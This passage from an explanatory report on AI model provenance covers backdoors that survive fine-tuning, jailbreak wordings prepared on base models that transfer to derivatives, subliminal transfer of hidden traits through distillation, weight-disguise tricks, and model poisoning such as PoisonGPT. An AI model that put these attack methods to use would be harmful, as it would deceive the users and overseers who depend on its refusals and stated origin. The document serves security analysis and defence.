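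*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that a backdoor partly survived fine-tuning. The backdoor made a model reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it, when the input reached a certain length. After researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news stories, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the stories correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

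Fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable remedy. It may remove a crude backdoor, but the user cannot tell from the model's ordinary performance whether it has done so. Cui and colleagues also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It caught 99% of inputs containing the trigger but also flagged 10% of harmless ones. If the insurer received 1,000 ordinary messages a day, its staff would have to investigate about 100 false alarms.

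These experiments used fine-tuning, and their results may not apply to other ways of making a derivative. Quantization changes each weight only slightly, so a backdoor would probably survive it. The effect of merging is harder to predict because merging dilutes each parent's weights, and it may depend on the compromised parent's share of the merged model.

### Attacks developed on the base model

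A derivative can also inherit a weakness that nobody planted. Anyone can download an open-weight base model and search for wordings that get past its refusals. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such wordings also work on models the attacker has never been able to use.

The team fine-tuned each of eight chat models separately on five datasets, two general, two on programming and one on mathematics. They prepared attacks for 100 harmful requests without using the derivative, and counted an attack as successful only if the same wording worked on both the base model and the derivative. With an established method, average success across the five derivatives ranged from 9.4% for the Llama-2-13B family to 39.6% for the Baichuan2-7B family. With the team's own method, which they designed to transfer, it ranged from 62.6% to 89.0%.

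When the team sent the harmful requests undisguised, the derivatives refused nearly all of them, just as the base models did. This differs from the lost refusals described in the previous section, perhaps because the team trained for only one pass through the data and with small adjustments. The insurer's model could therefore pass a simple refusal test and still be open to attacks that someone had prepared on its parent.

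Compression made little difference to how often the attacks succeeded. Among derivatives trained on the Alpaca collection, the average success rate across the eight families was about 75% for uncompressed versions, 76% for eight-bit copies and 74% for four-bit copies. Further training on human preferences lowered it to about 67%. The attacks also worked in 52% to 64% of cases on derivatives of two much larger Llama models, with 70 billion weights each. The team had trained those derivatives only with adapters, so full fine-tuning at that size might give a different result.

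Attacks usually worked best when the team had prepared them on the target's true parent, but many prepared on an unrelated model still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Those prepared on Llama-2-13B were much less successful, averaging about 37% against other model families.

These results give a company some reason to keep its base model secret, since attackers who know the base model can practise on it. But attackers can also try several popular base models or find out which one was used, as a developer did with Cursor's Composer 2. Secrecy also keeps customers from knowing which published attacks to test for.

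Fine-tuning sometimes stops an attack from transferring. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), which studied models that accept both images and text, found that images designed to attack a base model often failed against fully fine-tuned versions of it. The researchers consider this false reassurance because they then developed an attack that transferred better. In *Snare* (2026), attacks that worked well on three base models became ineffective once the researchers added adapters, but those adapters were part of a defence, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

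Tan and colleagues tested six existing defences against their own attack in four model families. Even with the best defence for each family, the attack succeeded between 47.4% and 66.8% of the time. They then tried rearranging the base model's weights before fine-tuning, in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. This reduced the attack's success rate to between 18.2% and 31.2%, but it protects a model only while the rearrangement remains secret. The insurer downloaded a finished derivative, so it would have had to rely on the publisher to rearrange the weights.

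### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that distillation can pass on a trait that does not appear in the training text, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the trait. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining sequences developed a preference for owls.

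According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect occurred as long as teacher and student shared a base model. Cloud and colleagues generally found no transfer between models that started from different weights. Their mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output can also move it closer to the other in unrelated respects.

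Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more detailed explanation. They write h(p, x) for a model's internal activity when it receives the system prompt p and the input x, and calculate the average effect of the instruction to have a trait:

v = average over x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

The result is a direction in the model's internal activity. A student trained on the teacher's numbers learned a very similar direction, even though it never saw the instruction. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the trait. Different models represent the same concept along different directions, which would explain why numbers that pass a preference from one copy of a model to another have little effect on a different model.

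van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment independently. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, smaller in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. The most striking result concerned politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from a neutral model.

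Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the numbers meant to promote them. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but less strongly than numbers did.

The team also checked whether someone could spot the problem by examining the data. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from a neutral teacher's. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A more sophisticated test might do better, but a developer who read through the numbers would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

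### How far subliminal learning depends on a shared base

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was fragile. It was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when the team trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A company could therefore suppress an inherited trait by writing its own system prompt, but testers could also miss the trait if their prompt differed from the one customers use.

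Tang, Anand and Paulo dispute part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They observed the effect after training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small research model. To challenge the requirement for a shared base, they also tested models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, and found some transfer in every combination.

The transfer of an animal preference from teacher to student was usually much weaker between unrelated models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the trained students preferred the chosen animal more than any student in a comparison group trained on neutral data. The median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students passed the same test, with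 a median increase of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, a different model family, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

The advantage of a shared base was smaller within the OLMo family, where the median increase was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models with different starting weights and data. A few pairs of different models also showed large effects, including one of 61.1 points between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order. A shared base therefore makes transfer much more likely, but transfer can also happen without one. All of these models were small, and the effect may be much stronger or weaker in the large models that companies sell.

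A false or missing lineage claim can hide this risk. Suppose the insurer's engineers buy 10,000 sample letters that another company generated with its model. They read the letters, remove anything strange and train their own model on the rest. If both models descend from the same base, a trait of the other company's model could pass to theirs without appearing in any letter. The engineers might have taken more care if they had known the models were related, but their model's card names a different base.

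Most of the experiments used harmless preferences, but Cloud and colleagues also transmitted harmful tendencies, and the Trump result shows that a transmitted trait can be politically sensitive.

### Tracing a flaw through incomplete records

Suppose researchers publish a security notice about a base model with 100 derivatives, 40 of which state their parent. A search of the metadata would find only those 40. If the insurer were running three of the derivatives, chosen at random, the search would find all three only about 6% of the time.

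The search also cannot show which derivatives still have the flaw. If the flaw survived in half of the derivatives that state their parent and half of those that don't, the search would return 20 affected models and 20 unaffected ones, and would miss another 30 affected models.

Some of the 60 missing models may have accurate cards. Suppose 15 of them descend from another derivative and correctly name it as their parent. If that derivative's card is blank, a search that follows links down from the base model will miss all 15. Others among the 60 may name the wrong base, as the insurer's model does, and their users would probably ignore the notice.

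Missing lineage also makes it harder to trace a problem to its source. If the insurer's model began to leak customer information, its engineers would want to know whether the fault came from their own changes, the model's immediate parent or an earlier ancestor. Cisco describes such investigations as manual and tedious. Its announcement includes no measurements of how often derivatives inherit a flaw, but the experiments suggest that this varies a great deal with the flaw and the later training.

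Lineage would matter less if the notice included the trigger or the attack, because the insurer could try it on every model it runs. Lineage would matter most if the researchers knew only that someone had tampered with the base model. The insurer would then have nothing specific to test for, and would have to decide which models to withdraw based mainly on what it knew about their ancestry.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that companies quarantine a model when they lack sufficient evidence about it, but have not yet tested how well this would work. A strict version would have kept the insurer's mislabelled model away from customers until someone had checked its origin, but it would also delay many harmless models whose publishers never filled in a model card.

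## Checking a lineage claim from the model itself

When a company quarantines a model because its ancestry is unclear, the best evidence is the model's weights, if they are public. Fine-tuning and merging leave much of a parent model's parameters recognisable. A June 2026 dispute over a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government is a good example of the method because the publisher eventually confirmed the main finding.

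### The claim about Rio 3.5

IplanRio, Rio de Janeiro's municipal IT company, released Rio 3.5 Open 397B with open weights and an MIT licence. The original model card survives in a copy by another user, Manusagents, titled *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*. In it, IplanRio described the model as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B", an open-weight model from Alibaba, and thanked the Qwen team. It also claimed large gains over Qwen, including a rise from 52.5 to 70.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line.

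The press repeated the account on launch day. Exame's *Prefeitura do Rio lança IA própria e supera modelos abertos* (2026) reported that the city had adapted Qwen, but noted that outsiders had yet to validate the scores. According to a project member cited in the article, Qwen scored 80.9 on a mathematics test, additional training raised the score to 84.5, and a technique that changes how the model reasons before answering raised it to 89.5. Readers would have concluded that IplanRio had trained the model itself.

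Nex-AGI, an AI laboratory at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, objected the same day, 14 June. It had published its own derivative of Qwen 3.5, called Nex-N2-Pro. 00INDEX, writing for the laboratory on GitHub, claimed in *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen* that Rio's weights were a direct merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen 3.5 and that there was no evidence of any training by IplanRio.

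00INDEX also wrote, unfairly, that IplanRio had presented Rio as an original model. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a Brazilian programmer's account of the affair, notes that the model card had listed Qwen as the base model almost from the start. The card left out Nex, but because Nex-N2-Pro is itself derived from Qwen, Rio did descend from Qwen, and a tool that tested only the stated ancestor would have confirmed the card's claim.

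### Rio's answers without its system prompt

Rio's developers had built in a system prompt telling the model "You are Rio". Nex-AGI removed it and asked the model 120 questions about its identity. According to AkitaOnRails, 95 of the answers (79.2%) named Nex, 88 named Nex-AGI and none named Rio. The model also recited Nex-AGI's account of the laboratory's background word for word, according to a copy of Nex-AGI's report, *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026).

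Nex-AGI, an interested party, reported the 79% figure, and AkitaOnRails did not repeat the test. Self-identification is stronger evidence than usual in this case because Nex is an obscure name. But IplanRio could have produced the same answers by distilling Nex into Qwen, without copying any of Nex's weights. To tell distillation from copying, an investigator has to examine the weights.

### Calculating the share of each parent

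Suppose Rio is a simple merge in which Nex has the share α and Qwen has the rest:

Rio = α·Nex + (1 − α)·Qwen

Subtracting Qwen from both sides gives

Rio − Qwen = α·(Nex − Qwen)

Let u stand for Nex − Qwen, the change that Nex-AGI made to Qwen, and v for Rio − Qwen, the change in Rio. If the model is a merge, v is a shrunken copy of u. The best estimate of the share is

α = (v·u)/(u·u)

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. A second measure, the cosine, tests whether the two changes point in the same direction:

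cos = (v·u)/(‖v‖‖u‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of u·u. The cosine is 1 if one change is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular. An example with three invented weights shows how this works.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| Nex | 1.10 | 1.90 | −0.40 |
| Rio | 1.06 | 1.94 | −0.44 |
| u = Nex − Qwen | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
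| v = Rio − Qwen | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.06 |

Then v·u = 0.006 + 0.006 + 0.006 = 0.018, and u·u = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03. The share is 0.018/0.03 = 0.6, and the cosine is exactly 1.

The share is meaningful only when the cosine is close to 1, because the formula gives a value for any model, including one unrelated to Nex. For example, if another developer had fine-tuned Qwen independently and ended up with the weights 0.95, 2.02 and −0.38, the formula would give a Nex share of about 0.17, but the cosine would be only 0.22.

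Subtracting the base model's weights before the comparison is just as important. The raw weights of Nex and this independent model have a cosine similarity of 0.996 because both sets are still close to Qwen's. Without the subtraction, any two fine-tunes of the same base would look nearly identical.

### What Nex-AGI measured

Rio is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, or about 17 billion of its 397 billion weights. Nex-AGI ran the calculation separately on different parts of the network, and AkitaOnRails reproduces the results.

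| Part of the model | Estimated share of Nex | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | about 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear-attention projections | about 0.586 | 0.984 |

These results fit a merge extremely well, but not perfectly. The shares are a little below 0.6 and differ slightly between parts. A cosine of 0.993 leaves 1.4% of the squared length of v unexplained, and a cosine of 0.984 leaves 3.2%.

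Rounding could account for some of this. Exame reports that Rio's files total 807 gigabytes, about two bytes per weight, which limits their precision. Fine-tuning changes weights very little, so small rounding errors can make up a noticeable part of the difference between two related models. A different merging recipe, or a little training after the merge, could also leave a remainder. The measurements are therefore very strong evidence of a merge, but weaker evidence for Nex-AGI's claim that IplanRio had done no training.

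If the fit is right, nearly everything that distinguishes the published Rio from Qwen came from Nex-AGI's work, because the 0.4 share of Qwen only moves the model back towards its starting point. Nex-AGI's work would also explain most of Rio's gains over Qwen. In AkitaOnRails' programming benchmark, Nex-N2-Pro scored 83 out of 100 and Qwen scored 42, but the benchmark covers only one kind of programming task and did not include Rio.

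### Why the match is not a coincidence

Two unrelated changes could easily point the same way with only three weights, but they almost never do with millions. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, so for a million weights it is around 0.001. A cosine of 0.98 would be nearly a thousand times as large. Nex-AGI wrote that Rio's weights matched the blend "to thousands of standard deviations", which is plausible for the larger parts of the network.

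That comparison exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because two fine-tunes of one base do not move in random directions. Developers train on overlapping question-and-answer datasets, reward the same formats and want many of the same skills. Even training data with different purposes can push a model in a similar direction. For example, training on harmless instructions moved Qwen3-8B towards a version trained on harmful answers. Two independent fine-tunes of Qwen might have a cosine of 0.1, which would be a hundred times the typical value for random directions but would not show copying.

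Rio should be compared with other fine-tunes of the same base. According to *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge*, Nex-AGI said it had looked at some and that they "cannot be explained as interpolations" between Qwen and Nex. Rio's match is also unusually consistent, since Nex-AGI found roughly the same share in all 60 layers. To produce this match independently, two teams would have to make almost the same change to every part of the network, in almost the same proportion.

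The calculation cannot show which model came first. If Rio is 0.6 Nex and 0.4 Qwen, then Nex is 1.67 Rio minus 0.67 Qwen, and the cosine is the same either way. Developers rarely build models the second way, but ruling it out requires release dates, training records or an admission. The calculation also cannot easily distinguish Nex-N2-Pro from a near-copy of it. If someone had lightly fine-tuned Nex and IplanRio had merged that version, the results would be much the same.

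### The publisher's correction

IplanRio confirmed the merge. The corrected model card for prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B* names Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen as parents. According to the card, the team then trained the merged model by on-policy distillation, in which a model generates its own answers and learns from a stronger model's response to them. IplanRio said it had mistakenly uploaded the merged version instead of the final one, apologised, and promised to publish the right files as soon as possible.

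Gonçalves (2026), in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*, reports that IplanRio blamed an operational failure that released test files early. The company also defended merging as a legitimate way to get good results cheaply, and noted that the licences of both parent models allow it. AkitaOnRails found the explanation possible but hard to accept because the correction came about an hour after the accusation.

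The weights are consistent with IplanRio having uploaded the wrong files, because Nex-AGI could analyse only what IplanRio had published. But that error cannot explain why the first model card left out Nex. By IplanRio's own account, the model it had meant to publish was built on the same merge and so had the same two parents, which means the omission would have been just as misleading with the right files.

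It is also unclear which model produced the scores on the original card. If they came from the distilled model, nobody outside the project has been able to test that model. If they came from the merge, IplanRio was taking credit for improvements that were mostly Nex-AGI's. Nex-AGI's training could also account for the 3.6-point gain in mathematics that the project member attributed to additional training.

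There is no sign that a corrected model followed. The card with the apology still contains only a promise of one, although Hugging Face's counter on the page showed 190,694 downloads in the previous month. If the corrected files appear, investigators could subtract the merge's weights from the new ones and see whether a substantial difference remains. Such a difference would show that someone had trained the model further, but not that they had done so before 14 June.

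Correcting one card did not correct the others. Manusagents' copy still describes the model as post-trained from Qwen and does not mention Nex. Another user, tarruda, offers a compressed version, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B-GGUF*. He credits both parents but says he has not verified the proportions himself. He also replaced Rio's chat template, the file that formats conversations for the model, because it contained misleading information about the training. He still likes the model, and finds that it sometimes works better than Nex-N2-Pro and doesn't get stuck in loops while reasoning.

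The missing parent also affected the licence. Both Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen 3.5 use Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify and redistribute a model but requires them to include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files. IplanRio had listed only MIT, so tarruda switched his version to Apache 2.0 to match the parents. A company relying on the original card would not have known to look for Nex-AGI's notices.

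### Disguised weights

Nobody had tried to alter Rio's weights to hide the model's origin, but a more determined publisher could. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so a publisher can shuffle them and rearrange the next layer's inputs to match. The weights then look different, but the model gives the same answers. Tan and colleagues used this kind of rearrangement to defend against attacks prepared on a base model.

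Swapping Rio's first and third weights in the earlier example gives −0.44, 1.94 and 1.06. The estimated share happens to stay at 0.6, but the cosine falls from 1 to about 0.05, so an investigator would wrongly conclude that the models were unrelated. To avoid this error, the investigator can undo the shuffle by matching up the neurons, or measure something that the shuffle doesn't change.

*Ghost in the Transformer*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, takes the second approach with a method called Ghost-Spec. A language model uses attention to decide which earlier words matter for the current one. It multiplies the representation of one word, x, by a matrix W_Q, and that of another, y, by a matrix W_K, then compares the results. Leaving aside the adjustment for word position, the score is

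(xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x(W_Q W_Kᵀ)yᵀ

The attention score depends on the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K only through their product. With single numbers in place of matrices, a publisher could change W_Q from 2 to 4 and W_K from 3 to 1.5, and the product would still be 6. In a real model, the publisher can multiply W_Q by an invertible matrix R and W_K by the transpose of R's inverse. Both matrices then look new, but R cancels out of the product.

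Ghost-Spec compares the singular values of these matrix products, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each of its main directions. Rotating the coordinates in which a model represents words doesn't change these values either. An investigator needs the weights of both models, but no prompts or training data.

Comparing singular values protects against disguise but discards much of the detail in the weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains nearly 17 million numbers but has only 4,096 singular values, and many different matrices share the same ones. Singular values can suggest that two models are related, but they cannot by themselves show the proportions in which models were merged. Long retraining also changes them, and a publisher willing to damage the model a little can distort them on purpose.

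### Finding a parent nobody has named

Nex-AGI knew which parent to test for because it recognised its own model. The insurer's engineers don't know, so they would have to compare their model with a catalogue of known models and see which come closest.

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, discussed earlier, searches a catalogue for a model's relatives, so the result depends on which models the catalogue contains. If a catalogue included Qwen but not Nex-N2-Pro, a search for Rio's relatives would return Qwen, and the user would conclude that the original model card was correct.

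A ranking of similar models is also much weaker evidence than the test that exposed Rio. When Chang and colleagues applied Cisco's method to the Nemotron models built on Qwen, Qwen models appeared more often than expected from their share of the catalogue, but on average about four in five of the closest matches were not Qwen models. An investigator can use such a list to choose which parents to test next, but it would be reckless to publish an accusation based on it.

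The calculation extends naturally to merges with several parents. Since the mainstream methods analysed in *modelDNA* all come close to a weighted average, an investigator can look for the shares λ that best fit

v ≈ λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + …

where each u is a candidate parent's difference from the common base. This works well if the candidates changed the base in clearly different ways. If two of them are nearly identical, many combinations fit about equally well, and the method may credit the wrong one. Adding more candidates also makes it easier to find a combination that fits by luck.

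The measured error rate of any such tool depends heavily on which pairs of models its developers tested. Telling a Llama model from a Qwen model is easy, and a tool tested only on pairs like that could look almost perfect. Disputes more often involve two models that are both acknowledged to descend from Qwen, and the question is whether one also copied the other. A false-positive rate measured on unrelated families is a poor guide to how often the tool would wrongly report copying between such models. A fair test would include many models trained independently from the same base, as well as true derivatives that someone had merged, compressed or disguised.

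### Checking a model through its outputs

When a company sells access to a model without releasing the weights, outsiders can compare only its behaviour. Anyone who can send prompts could ask the 40 one-word questions described earlier. These identify which known model is answering, but finding the ancestor of a new model is a different task. The insurer's model was an obscure derivative, so it would probably not have been among the known models.

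An investigator could still test whether a new model behaves more like one model family than another. The test may miss a derivative, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while leaving most of its weights close to the parent's. It might also wrongly label a distilled model a derivative, because distillation passes on behaviour without weights. Without its system prompt, Rio would have looked related to Nex whether it was derived from Nex's weights or distilled from Nex.

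Behavioural tests are therefore most useful as grounds for asking to see the weights, which is how Shang and colleagues use them in their scheme.

### Pangu and Qwen

The weight subtraction that exposed Rio requires models with the same layout. In the 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, only Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its weights have no counterpart in Qwen to subtract.

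The anonymous accusers, who called themselves HonestAGI, measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer of Pangu and Qwen, then compared how that variation changed from the first layer to the last. They reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models and argued that Huawei had built Pangu by reworking Qwen and training it further.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that it had developed and trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not continued training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. Using that code would explain similarities in the software but not in the weights.

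The Pangu correlation of 0.927 is much weaker evidence than the cosines in the Rio case, although the values are close. The Rio cosines measured agreement across millions of individual weights, after the investigators had removed what both models inherited from Qwen. The Pangu correlation compares curves with only a few dozen points each. Layers near the start and end of a language model often differ from those in the middle in similar ways, so two curves can rise and fall together without any copying.

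Outsiders could not independently verify Huawei's denial either. The company could have supported it with checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. If Huawei had trained Pangu from random numbers, the earliest checkpoints would show no resemblance to Qwen. Without such records or a neutral party repeating the analysis, an outsider has good reason to regard the accusation as unproven but cannot rule it out.

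### Solar Open and GLM

At the start of January 2026, Upstage, a contestant in South Korea's contest to develop a "sovereign" AI model, faced a similar accusation. The government was supporting companies that trained their own models from scratch. The head of Sionic AI, a Korean company, alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. If he had been right, Upstage could have lost its place in the contest.

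The main evidence was a very high cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation weights, the scaling factors that keep the signals inside a network at a manageable size. The accuser also pointed to a notice in Solar's published code that credited Zhipu's team. As with Pangu, shared code doesn't show that anyone copied weights.

The cosine was misleading because normalisation weights in almost any model are mostly positive and often start at 1. For example, the unrelated sets (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine of 0.99 only because all their numbers are near 1. Subtracting each set's average leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0.1), and the cosine drops to −0.5.

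Centring means removing what all models have in common before comparing them. It can also help with curves like those in the Pangu dispute. An investigator can average the curves of many unrelated models, subtract that average from the curve of each model in dispute, and compare only the residuals that are left. A strong match between residuals is more informative than one between the original curves because it can't come from the general shape that models share. But if the comparison group contains no models trained in a similar way, ordinary features of that kind of training will still look like signs of copying.

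Upstage held a public session within days and showed its training logs and checkpoints. It argued that normalisation weights make up a tiny part of the model and that unrelated models also score highly on the same measure. The accuser then apologised for not checking the claim more rigorously before making it.

Upstage refuted the accusation quickly because it had kept its records and was willing to show them. A hobbyist who had discarded the intermediate checkpoints would have found the same accusation much harder to answer. The accuser withdrew his claim, but it had already put the company's reputation and public support at risk. The claim rested on a number that he could have explained by running the same comparison on a third, unsuspected model as a simple control.

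### Distillation and private account records

IplanRio said it had distilled the final version of Rio from "a stronger model," but even the corrected model card does not name that model. If the promised weights are released, investigators could measure how much they differ from the merged model's weights, but could not determine which model's answers were used to train them.

Companies whose models serve as teachers may have better evidence, because they can see who sends them prompts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of harvesting answers from its Claude models to train their own. It said they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it had traced the activity using IP addresses, request details, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information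 from other companies.

Such records could convince someone able to inspect them, because thousands of accounts that send coordinated prompts and share payment details are hard to explain as ordinary customers. But outsiders had only Anthropic's summary of the evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Withholding the full records is convenient for Anthropic, but there are also legitimate reasons to do so, since publishing them could expose customers' data and teach others how to avoid detection.

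The records also can't show that a particular released model was trained on the answers, only that someone collected them, and perhaps who. The developer might have used the answers for testing or discarded them. Showing that the model was trained on them would take the developer's training records, or a distinctive pattern planted in the answers that later appeared in the model.

The House committees accuse Chinese developers of harvesting American models' outputs. Where this accusation relies on the American companies' own accounts, it is also hard for outsiders to check. An independent auditor could test it with access to both the provider's logs and the accused developer's training data. Without such an auditor, readers have to decide how far they trust the accuser. By contrast, anyone with enough storage and a copy of the three sets of weights could have checked Nex-AGI's claim about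 Rio.

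## Impersonated and substituted models, and what signatures can prove

Comparing weights, as Nex-AGI did with Rio, doesn't help someone who downloads a model and runs malicious code before comparing them. In May 2026, a repository on Hugging Face appeared to offer a model from OpenAI but gave Windows users software that stole their passwords.

### The fake OpenAI repository

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). An account called Open-OSS then published a repository under the same model name. HiddenLayer, the security company that exposed the repository, found that the account had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's genuine documentation (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The only difference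 was an instruction to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems.

The loader first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. It then called a function whose name suggested an integrity check on the files, but which turned off a security check on web connections and fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, the command started a series of downloads that ended with a program that collected saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On macOS and Linux, this step failed without an error message. All the harm that HiddenLayer describes came from the code accompanying the weights, so even a perfect test of the weights would have missed it.

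The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names following one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. HiddenLayer gives no figure for infected computers, and the download count doesn't provide one, since some downloads were probably automated and some real visitors may never have run the loader.

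The developers Jiang and colleagues interviewed relied on popularity and well-known publishers when choosing a model. The attackers faked the popularity and copied OpenAI's model card to exploit its reputation, but they had to publish under a different account name.

HiddenLayer also found that another account had earlier uploaded six repositories containing a nearly identical loader. One was named as a Qwen3.6 model distilled from the reasoning of Claude 4.6 Opus, and another had "Merged" in its name. Attackers can therefore use an attractive lineage claim as bait. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

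### PoisonGPT

Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* describes a 2023 demonstration in which the model itself was harmful. Their company, Mithril Security, changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME, a method that edits a model's weights to change its answer about a chosen subject. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon, but otherwise seemed to answer normally.

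The company uploaded the model under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the correct spelling. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face later disabled the page.

Huynh and Hardouin report that the original and edited models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language. They conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect this kind of edit. The ToxiGen result is weak support for that conclusion, because nobody would expect a test of toxic language to detect a false statement about the moon. But such edits are still hard to detect, since a tester would have to guess which fact someone had changed. Mithril Security was promoting a product for proving where models come from, so it had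 a commercial reason to stress the danger.

Unlike the fake Privacy Filter, PoisonGPT would have passed a scan for malicious code. Comparing its weights with those EleutherAI published would have revealed the edit.

### Sellers who serve a different model

A company that sells access to a model can advertise an expensive one, send requests to a cheaper one and keep the difference.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 services that hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024. They collected answers to the same prompts from each service and from Meta's published weights, then tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. Eleven services gave a different pattern of answers from the published weights. Compression, a watermark or fine-tuning could explain such a difference, so the result does not show that the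 11 services had swapped in another company's model.

Unofficial resellers offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the official services are unavailable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) found 17 such resellers whose services were used in 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight advertised models at each of three popular resellers. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 tests (45.8%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

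Some of these failures are hard to explain as cost-cutting. In four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But the resellers' models scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, where a model as small as GLM-4-9B would probably have done much worse. The tool may therefore have detected a real difference but misidentified the substitute.

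A correct match did not guarantee good service either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap test but answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money.

Resellers' models gave more harmful answers than the official versions in some safety tests and less harmful answers in others. Zhang and colleagues disguised harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. With one kind of disguise, Google's version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.05 at one reseller and 0.01 at OpenAI. The lower Gemini scores may not mean that the resellers were safer, because a service that gives worse answers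 in general may also give less useful answers to harmful requests. A researcher testing safety through a reseller could easily publish a misleading result about the official model.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version could answer and cheaper models tended to get wrong, and asked each question five times. Nine resellers differed noticeably from the official service on at least one model. These were seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more, though chance could explain the difference between the two groups (p = 0.07). At the worst reseller, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 40.9% of the questions correctly, while the official version answered all of them correctly.

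The team retested 35 reseller-model combinations 11 to 18 days later. Nine differed from the official service in both tests, five only in the first, and two only in the second. Some of these changes may be noise, but a seller can also change its supplier overnight, so a good result may soon be out of date.

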